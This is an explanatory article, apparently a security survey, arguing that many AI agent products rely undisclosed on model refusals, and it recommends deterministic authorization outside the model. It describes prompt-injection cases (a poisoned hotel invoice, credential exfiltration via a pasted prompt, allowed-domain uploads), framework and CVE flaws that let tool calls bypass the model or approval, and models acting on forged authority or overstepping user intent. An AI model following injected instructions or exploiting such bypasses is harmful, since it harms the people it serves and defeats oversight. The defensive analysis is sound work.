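# Hidden reliance on model refusals in the security design of AI systems

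## What a refusal is, and how a security design comes to depend on it

Training teaches large language models to decline some requests and, less reliably, to ignore instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page or email. Together these tendencies make up the refusal layer of an AI system. System-level controls are protections outside the model, such as permission checks, sandboxes, network rules, filters, and required human approval for an action.

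For some routes to harm in an AI product, no control outside the model would stop the action, and the only protection is that the model usually declines. Many products are described as having layers that back each other up, which is wrong for these routes. A design has a hidden reliance on refusals if it contains such a route and its description does not mention it.

### What an agent consists of

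The problem is most serious for agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI model that directs its own processes and tool use, and divides an agent into four parts. The model does the reasoning. The harness is the software that gives the model its context and carries out its tool calls. Tools are services such as email or an expense system. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files and networks it can reach. Security specialists would add two more parts. Credentials are the keys and tokens the agent uses to sign in to services, often with the rights of an employee or a whole department. Outside content is everything the agent reads that its owner did not write.

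The model never touches the expense system directly. It produces text, some of which names a tool and its arguments in a fixed format, and the harness turns that text into an action. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, built agents using only an off-the-shelf model with a list of tools in its context, without memory or a planner. Their tools covered wire transfers, patient records and changes to students' grades. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, locate one of the basic failures of agent systems in the step from text to action. The failure begins when the software treats the model's output as ready to run.

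### One request, from start to finish

In Anthropic's example, an employee asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, pulls out the amount and the vendor, picks a category and files the claim. If the expense system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether it should look up the company's policy before trying again.

Now suppose an attacker hides an instruction in the hotel's invoice for the agent to mail the rest of the folder to an outside address. This is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content an agent reads, or slips them into a user's prompt, and the model follows them as if they were legitimate.

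Several protections could stop that email, each at a different point. A guard model, a separate classifier that judges prompts, responses or actions, could flag the invoice before the main model reads it. If it doesn't, the refusal layer comes next, and the main model may treat the line as part of a document and continue with the hotel bill. If the model instead emits a call to the mail tool, the harness can run a permission check. The strict form is per-call authorization, which checks whether this tool call, with this recipient and this attachment, is permissible now. The harness can also show the call to the employee for approval; Anthropic lets users set an action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". Finally, a sandbox, an isolated space with limits on files and network traffic, could have blocked access to the folder or the connection to the outside address.

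A busy company might well set the mail tool to "always allow", because the agent sends confirmations all day, and let the sandbox pass traffic to the company's mail server, because otherwise no confirmation would arrive. Its guard model might look for abusive language and familiar attack phrases, and the invoice has neither. With these settings, only the refusal protects the company against this email, although a diagram of the product shows five layers.

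### Why a refusal is not a rule

A permission check returns the same answer every time it receives the same tool name, arguments and requester identity. A model's refusals come from training on examples, and the model samples each answer from a probability distribution, so it can refuse a request one time and comply with the same request another time.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often models respond differently to the same harmful request. Four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters each received 876 harmful requests twenty times, with different random seeds and temperatures (the setting that governs how much chance enters the choice of words). Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests drew more than one verdict among refusal, partial answer and full compliance. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks its likeliest next word,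 the verdict varied for 5 to 12 percent of requests, though some of that variation came from the grading model rather than the model under test. Some changes were only from a refusal to a hedged partial answer, so not every change is a serious failure. Verdicts varied by far the most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for requests about self-harm. Larger commercial models may well be more consistent, but a single refusal in testing does not show that a model will refuse the same request every time.

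Another weakness is that models learn to refuse mainly in words. Gupta and colleagues posed each harmful request in plain chat and again with tools available, then checked the tool calls against fixed rules. One rule, for example, flags a call if its approval ticket field is empty. Of the requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10 percent (Command R 7B) and 52 percent (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe call once tools were available. The lower figure makes Command R look safer than it was, because it called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Safety reminders in the system prompt cut the rate for Gemma 3 27B from 25 percent to 3 percent, but for Mistral 7B only from 25 percent to 23 percent. The tool versions of the prompts named the tools, so the wording may explain some of the gap. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports the same pattern in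 every frontier model it covers, so the problem is not limited to smaller open models.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) concludes that deployers cannot treat a written refusal as proof that the model withheld the tool call. In its experiments, training models to refuse in text sometimes led them to withhold harmful tool calls too, but two other models also stopped making tool calls on harmless requests. A model may also act on a request after identifying it as suspicious. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) counted 509 executions in tests with forged claims of authority, and in 25 of them the model stated that the claim was forged and went ahead in the same response. This varies by model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did hold back once they had detected the forgery.

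*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) makes a more fundamental objection. A model can in principle recognize harmful text because the harm is in the words. But an action is often harmful only because it exceeds the authority somebody granted, and a wire transfer looks the same whoever ordered it. On this argument, the model's inputs lack the information it needs, and training cannot supply it. This is slightly overstated, since a developer can write into the prompt who may do what. But tool-using models cannot authenticate the text they act on, as *aiAuthZ* (2026) observes, and an attacker can write the same sentences as the developer.

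Rules have blind spots too. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that a rule that matches strings of characters can miss a reworded command that a model would recognize. Unlike a model, though, such a rule fails the same way every time. This consistency helps an attacker who finds the gap, but it helps a tester just as much because the tester needs to find the gap only once.

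### Three ideas from older computer security

Security engineers had words for most of this long before language models.

A system's trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software mechanisms that enforce its security policy, according to the entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute. Engineers try to keep it small and predictable, because a fault anywhere in it can break the policy. If only a refusal prevents a request from leading to a harmful action, the model is part of the trusted computing base. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) compare this with the hardware flag that stops a processor from running data as code, and ask whether anyone could build memory protection on a flag that worked only with some probability. A check that blocks 99 percent of unauthorized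 requests still lets 1 percent through, and an attacker can search for requests that succeed.

The principle of complete mediation comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), in which Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." They meant this to cover start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and they distrusted systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies warn about the same shortcut in their 2026 guidance on agents, because an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" if software checks permissions only once, at start-up. A refusal cannot provide complete mediation, because it acts only on what passes through the model. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to deny access by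 default and grant exceptions. A mechanism that allows access by default and tries to pick out the bad cases tends to fail by allowing access it should deny, and nobody notices in normal use. Refusals work this way, because the model goes along with everything except what it recognizes as wrong.

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler that had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing records. The compiler held authority from two sources and had no way to specify which one it was using.

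The expense agent is in the same position, since it has the employee's rights and receives the hotel's instructions. Designers can fix this confusion in ordinary software. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C doubts that they will ever be able to fix it fully in language models. A database can keep commands and data apart, whereas a model only predicts what comes next in a run of text. David C therefore advises designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards outside the model, and to ask what an attacker could do with direct access to its tools.

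### How the refusal layer goes missing

A design that counts on refusals can lose them in any of these ways:

- A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its training tells it to decline, can defeat even a model that reliably turns down plainly harmful requests, as Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude.
- An injected request can look so ordinary that there is nothing to refuse, since alignment training, in the account of *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026), handles only the objectives an agent recognizes as harmful.
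- People who hold a model's weights can edit the refusals out, which takes minutes on consumer hardware according to Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, and altered copies of popular models circulate within days of release.
- Testers sometimes choose a reduced-refusal model, one that somebody has trained, modified or configured to decline less, as *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) did for sandboxed security tasks, and the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion is the case to keep in mind here.
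- An operator can swap in a cheaper or newer model that refuses less, or refuses different things.
- An action can run without passing through the model at all, as when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, executed commands from a project's settings file at start-up, a flaw that Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes.

Swapping the model needs no attacker. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* gave three models the same safeguard, written into the prompt. One treated "please execute" as authorization and let through 100 percent of the dangerous cases, under a scoring rule that counts an unanswered request for confirmation as execution. The other two were too cautious on legitimate operations. Claude Opus 5 asked for confirmation in 28 percent of those calls and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in about 63 percent. Across the 15 models in *aiAuthZ*, refusal was uneven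 and did not improve with price.

### The arithmetic of reliance

For any one route to harm, two things have to happen. The model has to issue the harmful call, and everything outside the model has to let it through. In symbols:

P(harm) = P(model complies) × P(controls miss | model complies)

The vertical bar means "given that". The second factor is the miss rate of the system-level controls, which is the share of harmful cases they fail to stop among those where the model has already complied.

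Suppose the model complies with 1 percent of attacks and the controls miss 30 percent of the resulting calls. Then 0.3 percent of attacks end in harm, or 30 in every 10,000. Without the refusal layer, the model complies with every attack, so 30 percent end in harm, or 3,000 in every 10,000, even though the controls are unchanged.

In a second design, the model complies 30 percent of the time and the controls miss 1 percent. The harm rate is again 0.3 percent, so a test that counts only completed attacks cannot distinguish the two designs. Without refusals, the rate rises to 1 percent in the second design and 30 percent in the first. Removing refusals multiplies the harm rate by one divided by the compliance rate, so the more often a model refuses, the more its refusals can mask weak controls.

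Both factors vary. The first depends on how persistent the attacker is. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in roughly 0.1 percent of single attempts, and in about 5 to 6 percent of cases when the attacker had 100 tries and could adapt. The second factor depends on which calls get past the model, because wording that works on the model may also work on a guard model. A miss rate measured on easier attacks can therefore be too low, and multiplying the miss rates of separate layers can understate the risk.

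An average miss rate also hides differences between routes. Suppose attackers have ten equally common routes, and fixed rules always close seven of them and never close the other three. The average miss rate is 30 percent, but on the three open routes it is 100 percent. On those routes the formula reduces to P(harm) = P(model complies), so the model's refusal is the only defense. An attacker who can choose a route will not choose at random. A design has hidden reliance on refusals when it leaves routes like these open and does not disclose them.

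### Declared and hidden reliance

Designers usually end up building a system this way without intending to, because the rule they need is hard to write. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745, an entry in a software project's tracker, that the work is done. The agent should have permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change. Developers cannot list the right permissions for every task in advance, so they give the agent broad access and rely on the model's judgment to limit what it does. The procurement agent in the guidance from ASD's ACSC is given access to financial systems, email and contracts simply to reduce friction. Asking a human to approve each action is not a very good substitute for precise permissions. Anthropic found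 that Claude Code users approved about 93 percent of permission prompts, and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them.

There is a fair case for relying partly on the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) grants that model-level defenses can substantially reduce successful attacks, while controls outside the model take engineering time and can get in the way of useful work. It objects to making the model the sole boundary, because natural-language instructions are ambiguous and the model's behavior varies from run to run. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) calls the model "a useful proposer but a poor place to store final authority", and would leave the decision to a deterministic check when an action takes effect.

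Where such a check is missing, the designer can at least say so. Anthropic does this in its account of containment. It writes that defenses at the model layer shape only what an agent "tends to do", and that this layer has to compensate where defenses in the environment are not available. It also reports that Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces many human approvals with automated ones, catches roughly 83 percent of overeager actions before they run. Anthropic's model layer includes classifiers as well as the trained model, so part of the reliance it declares is on guard models. A customer who reads this can still decide whether to accept the remaining risk from the 17 percent or so that are missed, add a network rule, or keep certain files off the machine.

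The company with the expense agent has no such statement. Its security review records a permission check and a sandbox, both working as configured. If the company moves to a cheaper model, nobody will have a reason to reopen the review, because it doesn't mention the model.

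## Tool calls that run because the model asked for them

The permission check in that security review may cover less than its name suggests. Developers usually build agents on a framework, a software library that supplies most of the harness. In several popular frameworks, the built-in check confirms only that the agent has a mail tool. It does not check the recipient or attachment against anything the company has approved, so it allows an email to a stranger as well as a hotel confirmation.

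### From the model's output to an action

Suppose an agent manages payouts for an online shop, and a planted instruction causes its model to try to change the bank account that receives the shop's money. The model's reply names the payout tool and gives the attacker's account as an argument. As Anthropic describes this step for Claude, the developer's own application runs the calls to any tools the developer defines.

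The framework first looks up the name of the tool the model requested. LangChain, an open-source framework, extracts a tool name and an input from the model's output, then looks for the name in a table of tools the developer registered. Its companion LangGraph and another framework, LlamaIndex, use similar tables. If the name is missing, LlamaIndex sends the model a message that the tool does not exist, but raises no security alert.

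LangChain's shared tool code then usually validates the arguments against the tool's schema, which might specify that an account is a string of text and an amount is a number. The attacker's account number is also a string, so it passes.

The framework now calls the tool, which signs in to the payment service with the application's own key. The payment service receives this as an ordinary request from a paying customer.

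*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) uses the term "capability gating" for the choice of which tools an agent has. A developer makes that choice when setting up the agent, but per-call authorization has to be repeated because it depends on the values in each call. An agent that issues refunds needs the refund tool on its list, but having the tool there doesn't establish who should get the money. Software that accepts any well-formed request for a listed tool lets the model supply both the request and the permission for it, which makes the agent a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

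### The June 2026 audit

Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher in Chile, audited the public code of specific versions of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit looked for a deterministic check that runs after the model's output and before the action, examines the argument values, and denies the call if anything goes wrong. None of these packages had such a check by default.

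| Framework | What limits the agent by default | What happens to the argument values |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain / LangGraph | The list of registered tools, and a check on the shape of the input | No policy check; callbacks can observe a call but cannot be relied on to veto it |
| LlamaIndex | The list of registered tools | No check at the point where calls run; human approval exists only if a tool's author codes it |
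| Stripe Agent Toolkit | A fixed list of permitted actions, and the scope of the Stripe key | The toolkit forwards amount, customer, payment and redirect address as the model gave them |

Stripe's toolkit is the one most directly connected to real money. A restricted key is useful because it can bar an agent from making any refunds, but it cannot limit the agent to refunds the shop owes. The audit covers only public code, and Stripe's remote servers may add other checks. Mellafe Zuvic tested no live service and does not claim to have found a software vulnerability. The finding concerns documented design choices that leave authorization to the integrator, the developer who builds a product on the framework.

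To show that the gap has consequences, Mellafe Zuvic built a small demonstration with real LangChain tools and a mock shop. Fixed output stood in for a compliant model and always requested that payouts go to an attacker's account, so a refusal could not hide the result. LangChain's normal path ran the call and changed the payout account. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the identical call through an outside policy that listed one verified account, the shop's own. The policy denied the call, so the tool never ran. A companion demonstration reproduced the first half, the unauthorized change, in LlamaIndex.

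The demonstration is simple, and an experienced LangChain developer could have predicted the result from the code. It is useful because it holds everything constant except the check. It involves no attack technique or quirk of a particular model, so a better-trained model would not change the result.

### ScopeGate's five checks

The outside policy in the demonstration is ScopeGate, a program that Mellafe Zuvic wrote to sit between the model and the tools. It applies five rules in order, and no language model takes part in the decision:

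1. The tool must appear in the policy. ScopeGate denies calls to unlisted tools, including misspelled versions of listed ones.
2. Arguments that matter for security, such as an account or a destination, must have values on an approved list.
3. For payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Where the policy requires it, the call must come with an idempotency key, a label that helps a payment system recognize a repeat of the same request. The key has to come from trusted software, not from the model.
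5. ScopeGate denies anything that has not passed all of the above, and treats its own errors as denials.

As long as the model has no influence on the policy, an injected instruction can change the account in the model's request but not the list of approved accounts that ScopeGate checks it against. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy derive from any model's output at any stage, including the first draft. A team that has a coding assistant draft its list of approved accounts would violate this condition.

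Mellafe Zuvic tested the gate with 48 prepared attacks, which used tricks such as invisible characters, lookalike letters, wrong data types and odd amounts. None got through. An earlier prototype had let one through, in which the amount was "not a number", a special value computers use for undefined results. The prototype only rejected amounts above the ceiling, and any comparison with this value comes out false, so the attack passed. The current rule requires the amount to be within range, so it rejects the value. The prototype's failure was repeatable, so one test was enough to expose it.

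In a second test, the attacker was a language model, GLM-5.2, which had 40 rounds and received the reason for each denial. ScopeGate denied all 29 of its unauthorized attempts. Nine other rounds produced malformed requests, and the remaining two produced legitimate calls, which ScopeGate allowed.

Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges that these zeros apply only to the attacks tried in the paper, and leaves longer adaptive attacks, timing attacks and attempts to poison the policy through other agents for future work. The evidence that ScopeGate lets legitimate calls through is even weaker. It wrongly denied none of ten harmless calls, but if those ten are a fair sample of normal traffic, the true rate of wrongful denials could still be as high as about 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, and a shop that saw a quarter of its legitimate refunds fail would soon switch the gate off.

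The design is also limited because the published rules check only one call at a time. A refund below the ceiling, to a customer on the approved list who is owed nothing, satisfies all five rules. So does a long series of such refunds, if each has its key. The model's judgment is still the only protection against these calls, unless something else in the product keeps a running total or compares the refund with an order. ScopeGate prevents refunds to a stranger's account, but a company that installs it should say in its documentation that undeserved refunds are still possible.

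### What a change of model does

With default dispatch, nothing outside the model stops the payout call, so the harm rate on that route equals the model's compliance rate. Mellafe Zuvic's companion benchmark roughly indicates how much that rate can vary.

The benchmark gave 27 models injected instructions that presented a dangerous action as a necessary step in the user's task, then counted how often each model issued an unauthorized call. Twelve cheaper models, of the kind companies choose for high-volume work, attempted the call at a mean rate of 0.603, compared with 0.189 for 15 flagship models. The attempts took place in a sandbox, with no real money or secrets at stake. The rates measure what happens once an attack reaches the model and do not predict how often a business will lose money.

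The comparison between price tiers is fairly weak evidence. It has no confidence interval, some flagship models scored badly, and one author wrote all the attacks. The cheaper group includes GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, so age may explain part of the difference. *aiAuthZ* found no such link with price. The averages are not a reliable guide to how any particular cheap model behaves.

The evidence is stronger for differences between individual models. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no unauthorized attempts in the benchmark, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model from the same family, made them in 98 percent of trials. A team that tested its payout agent with Pro would have recorded a perfect score. If it had then switched to Flash-Lite and changed nothing else, nearly every such attack would have produced a call that the framework runs.

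The wording of the attack matters almost as much as the model. Mellafe Zuvic compared the task-related wording with a crude version that simply requested the same action. Mistral Large attempted the action in response to 2.7 percent of the crude requests and 45.9 percent of the task-related ones. For Gemma 3 12B, the rate rose from zero to 57.1 percent. Testers who try only the crude version will therefore tend to overestimate the refusal layer.

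A model that rarely complies on average can still comply every time on a particular route. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model built on Llama 3.1, attempted only 4 percent of the task-related attacks in Spanish. In a separate Spanish payment scenario, it issued the unauthorized payout call in all ten trials. ScopeGate denied all ten calls because the attacker's account was not on the list. Mellafe Zuvic ran a compressed copy of the model without its native tool-calling feature, so neither figure is a fair measure of Latam-GPT, but the difference between them is a reason to test each route separately.

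### Agents that pass authority to other agents

ScopeGate deals with one agent and its tools. In many products, a main agent gives sub-agents parts of a job and the credentials to do them. Often these are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them, and the main agent passes them on with all their permissions. A sub-agent assigned to read one calendar may then be able to read the whole mailbox.

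*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, August 31, 2026) examines this arrangement. It holds that an agent must be unable to exceed its delegated authority even when an attacker fully controls its output. It considers four threats: misuse of legitimate authority, credential theft, escalation to permissions the task does not need, and a compromised sub-agent with too much access. From these it derives eight requirements, the central one being that software outside the model makes the authorization decisions.

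They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, and the agent's out-of-scope tool calls went through. They inspected the code that executes tools in two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three frameworks met any of the eight requirements by default. They also read the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, without running anything. MCP did somewhat better, since its rules tie each token to a particular server and provide for tokens that expire quickly. But it has no mechanism for narrowing authority each time one agent delegates to another.

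Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this problem, and their two tables are inconsistent on whether MCP partly covers key rotation, revocation and audit records. Neither point weakens the main finding much. Their result for LangGraph matches Mellafe Zuvic's, which they cite as concurrent work, and anyone can check the named versions.

The proposed remedy is a broker, a small program that issues a new token at each handover. The token covers only the sub-task, expires soon, and works only for the agent that receives it. In 2,000 simulated handovers, a compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 in the environment when it had a bearer credential. The simulated bearer credential was set up to open everything, so the comparison illustrates a principle and does not measure real products. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged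 tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second, so speed is no reason to leave the decision to the model.

A stolen token did work when the attacker could also present the victim's identity, as the design assumes. The broker has not yet run inside any of the frameworks with a live model. Because the broker works with pairs of a tool and a resource, a company would still want something like ScopeGate to check the amount of a payment.

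Real deployments often lack more basic protection. Zhou and colleagues, cited by Dantuluri and Sundi, measured 7,973 live MCP servers and found that more than 40 percent offered tools with no authentication. Anyone who finds such a server can call its tools directly, without having to persuade a model.

### Calls that no model requested

So far the model has at least been able to decline. In "The CoreBreak Attack", a talk at the security conference Black Hat on August 5, 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi showed how to remove that opportunity. According to a listing by the security company Straiker, the attack exploits the platform's own trust model to turn agents into a means of stealing credentials.

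The flaw in Amazon's cloud service involved how agent software resumes after a pause. The software sometimes has to pause after the model requests a tool. When it resumes, the last message in the conversation is that request, and the software can run the tool without consulting the model again. This is reasonable if the software wrote every message in the history itself. According to AWS's bulletin, *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), its managed harness also accepted such a message from a caller. An authenticated user could therefore bypass the model and its associated security controls to run a tool, but only one that the customer had configured. AWS now rejects these messages before they reach the agent, and customers did not have to do anything.

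Google's Agent Development Kit had a related fault in its approval step. Someone able to insert events into a session's history could forge the confirmation that lets a tool run. According to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), the software did not verify that the tool belonged to the agent, that the tool needed confirmation, or that the confirmed arguments matched the original call. Google rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

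Vercel, which provides web development tools, had a fault in its packages that connect coding agents to tools outside the agents' sandbox. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail*, the connecting program trusted any process whose command line contained the path of an approved script. Untrusted code already inside the sandbox could meet that condition.

*CoreBreak*, an analysis on the independent security blog trackr.live, criticizes the news coverage, pointing out that the three attacks require quite different footholds. It found no public evidence that anyone had used the attacks outside research. In all three, the software ran a tool without reliable evidence that a model had requested it. The model's compliance rate in the previous section's formula is therefore effectively 1, however well the model refuses. A guard model that inspects prompts and responses doesn't help if the call never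 passes through it.

To stop requests from bypassing the model, Vercel's repaired connecting program now accepts a request only with a short-lived, single-use authorization that matches the tool name and input of an observed model event, according to AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-64651 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details*. This establishes that the call came from the model, but not that it is permissible, because a model that has followed an injected instruction also produces a genuine event. ScopeGate would deny a payout to an unapproved account whether a model or an intruder wrote the call, provided the call has to pass through it. However, it would accept a forged call with approved values, so a payment agent needs both checks.

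### Whether authorization is the integrator's job

Defenders of these defaults usually argue that whoever builds the product is responsible for authorization. AWS's documentation, for example, makes "caller authorization and input validation a customer responsibility". Dantuluri and Sundi similarly observe that none of the frameworks they examined claims to be an authorization system.

This argument has considerable merit, because a framework's developers cannot know which bank accounts a shop trusts or how large a refund its staff may approve, and integrators can add a check. Strands Agents, an open-source framework for which AWS publishes security bulletins, has a hook that runs before each tool call and can cancel it, as Classmethod's *I tried out the Interventions feature of Strands Agents* demonstrates. AWS also sells a policy service in which customers write rules about who may do what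 to which resource. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore gateway* (2026) describes how this service deterministically allows or denies each request and records the decision in the audit log.

The defense works less well for flaws that integrators could not have been expected to find. A developer who used Google's confirmation step had required approval for risky tools, as the defense says integrators should, but the framework failed to match the approval to the call. Strands Agents documents a comparable trap. Its *Trusted Message History* warns that in the Python version, a tool call in the latest message runs "with no model call in between". Amazon's fix to its managed service did not change this behavior, and trackr.live found it still in the code in early August. An integrator can prevent the problem with a line or two of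 code that accepts only plain text from users, but first has to know that a message can contain a tool call.

A better test is whether the suppliers get authorization right in tools they write themselves. In July and August 2026, AWS published four bulletins about ready-made tools for Strands Agents, all with the same kind of mistake:

- The tool for running operating system commands asked a human for approval, but AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) reports that the model could set an argument called "non_interactive", and that prompt injection could bypass the approval.
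- Three memory tools kept customers' data apart by a single label, and the model could choose the label, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-19111* (2026).
- A web request tool let operators restrict a credential to approved hosts. It also let the model choose a proxy, an intermediate server for the traffic, as AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) describes.
- One of the memory tools let the model set the address of the database it connected to, which AWS's *CVE-2026-15746* (2026) classes as a credential disclosure flaw.

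In each case, the model could set an argument that only the operator should have controlled. A check on tool names and argument types would have passed all four, since the arguments were part of the published schema. The supplier's own developers made this mistake four times in one package, so some integrators will probably make it too.

The integrator has to write the policy, but the framework could provide the point where it is enforced and refuse to run tools that move money or send data until a policy exists. ScopeGate already refuses to run unlisted tools, which requires no knowledge of the integrator's business. But a new developer's first agent would do nothing useful until the developer had written some rules, which may be partly why the audited frameworks run the call instead.

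## What sandboxes, approvals and isolation designs still leave to the model

A gate like ScopeGate needs a prewritten list of the values each tool may receive. Nobody can write that list for a coding agent that runs arbitrary commands on a developer's laptop. Such products mostly limit what the agent can reach, or require a decision on each command before it runs. Anthropic described in May 2026 how several of these controls failed in its own products.

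### File and network limits

A limit on files or network traffic holds no matter how the model behaves. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read files but write only inside the project folder, and it blocks the network by default. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The only parts of the user's disk visible there are a folder the user has chosen and a settings folder. Credentials stay in the real computer's keychain, so no instruction can make code inside the virtual machine send them out.

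In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher ran an exercise without such a limit. The researcher, writing like a colleague asking for a small favor, emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 retries.

Anthropic's defenses at the model layer look for a conflict between what the user wants and what the agent is doing. An injected instruction in a web page usually creates one, because the user asked for a summary and the agent starts mailing files. Here the instruction was in the user's own message and Claude followed it, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. In principle the model could have refused to send credentials to a stranger, but Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the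 same script would have sent them too. The 24 out of 25 figure applies to one well-made prompt and is not a general failure rate, but it is far higher than the 0.1 percent in the benchmark mentioned earlier.

Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped this, through a network rule that blocks the outgoing request and a file boundary that blocks access to the credentials. The Claude Code sandbox permits reads, so its default settings include only the network rule.

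The model still decides what to do within the limits set for it. Cowork can make a folder read-only, or allow changes but no deletions, but a user who wants a spreadsheet corrected has to allow writing, and the model then decides what to write. Some software also runs outside the limits. Anthropic moved Cowork's local connectors, the programs that link it to other software on the computer, out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them have to work with local databases. It now treats them like any other software the user chooses to install, so the virtual machine does not restrict what they do. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the sandbox for each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can lead that process to run a command without the sandbox.

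### Allowed domains

Most agents need some network access, so operators give them a list of allowed domains. Cowork's list had to include api.anthropic.com because the product calls Anthropic's own service. Someone outside the company reported a way to abuse this. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account. The proxy that enforced the list allowed the upload because the domain was approved.

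Anthropic now suggests treating each entry on the list of approved domains as a "capability grant", rather than as a filter on destinations as it had before, because the agent gains every function that the domain offers. Approving one trusted company's address had also allowed uploads to any account at that company. Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which passes only requests that carry the machine's own session token. The proxy has to be inside the machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

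That repair was possible because the correct rule is simple, since a Cowork session needs only one account. It is harder to write a rule for email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected prompt can still make the model send sensitive data in a plausible message. The company with the expense agent is in this position, and unless something checks each message, the model decides who receives the receipts. Logs are little help afterwards because, according to Anthropic, they show only a successful, authorized call.

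### Approval prompts

The value of an approval prompt depends on how often people decline dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97 percent of prompts, up from the 93 percent Anthropic had reported earlier. Most commands are harmless, so this does not prove that users are careless.

Anthropic therefore commissioned a more direct test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it, which gives this control a miss rate of about 86 percent in the formula from the first section. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own machines, so they may have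 been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was about to replace manual approval as the default. But even if real users caught three times as many, more than half of the dangerous commands would run.

Simon Willison, the developer who named prompt injection, predicted in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Many users now avoid some or all approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and about half of active command-line users have written standing rules that let some commands run without asking.

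People seem to pay more attention to approval requests that are larger and less frequent. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably poor rather than dangerous, so the gap may overstate how much reviewing plans improves safety.

### Automatic approval by a classifier

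Claude Code's auto mode has a second model, a classifier, decide whether to approve the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads, searches and edits inside the project go ahead without this check, while shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go to the classifier. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not see the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision, or the tool outputs, where injected instructions usually are. A quick first stage errs toward blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about the actions the first stage flagged.

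The full system blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The 17 percent corresponds to the 83 percent catch rate mentioned earlier, but with only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a forced update that overwrites the project's history.

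Auto mode still did far better than the testers, blocking 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. Adding the testers' review would have helped very little, because they caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through.

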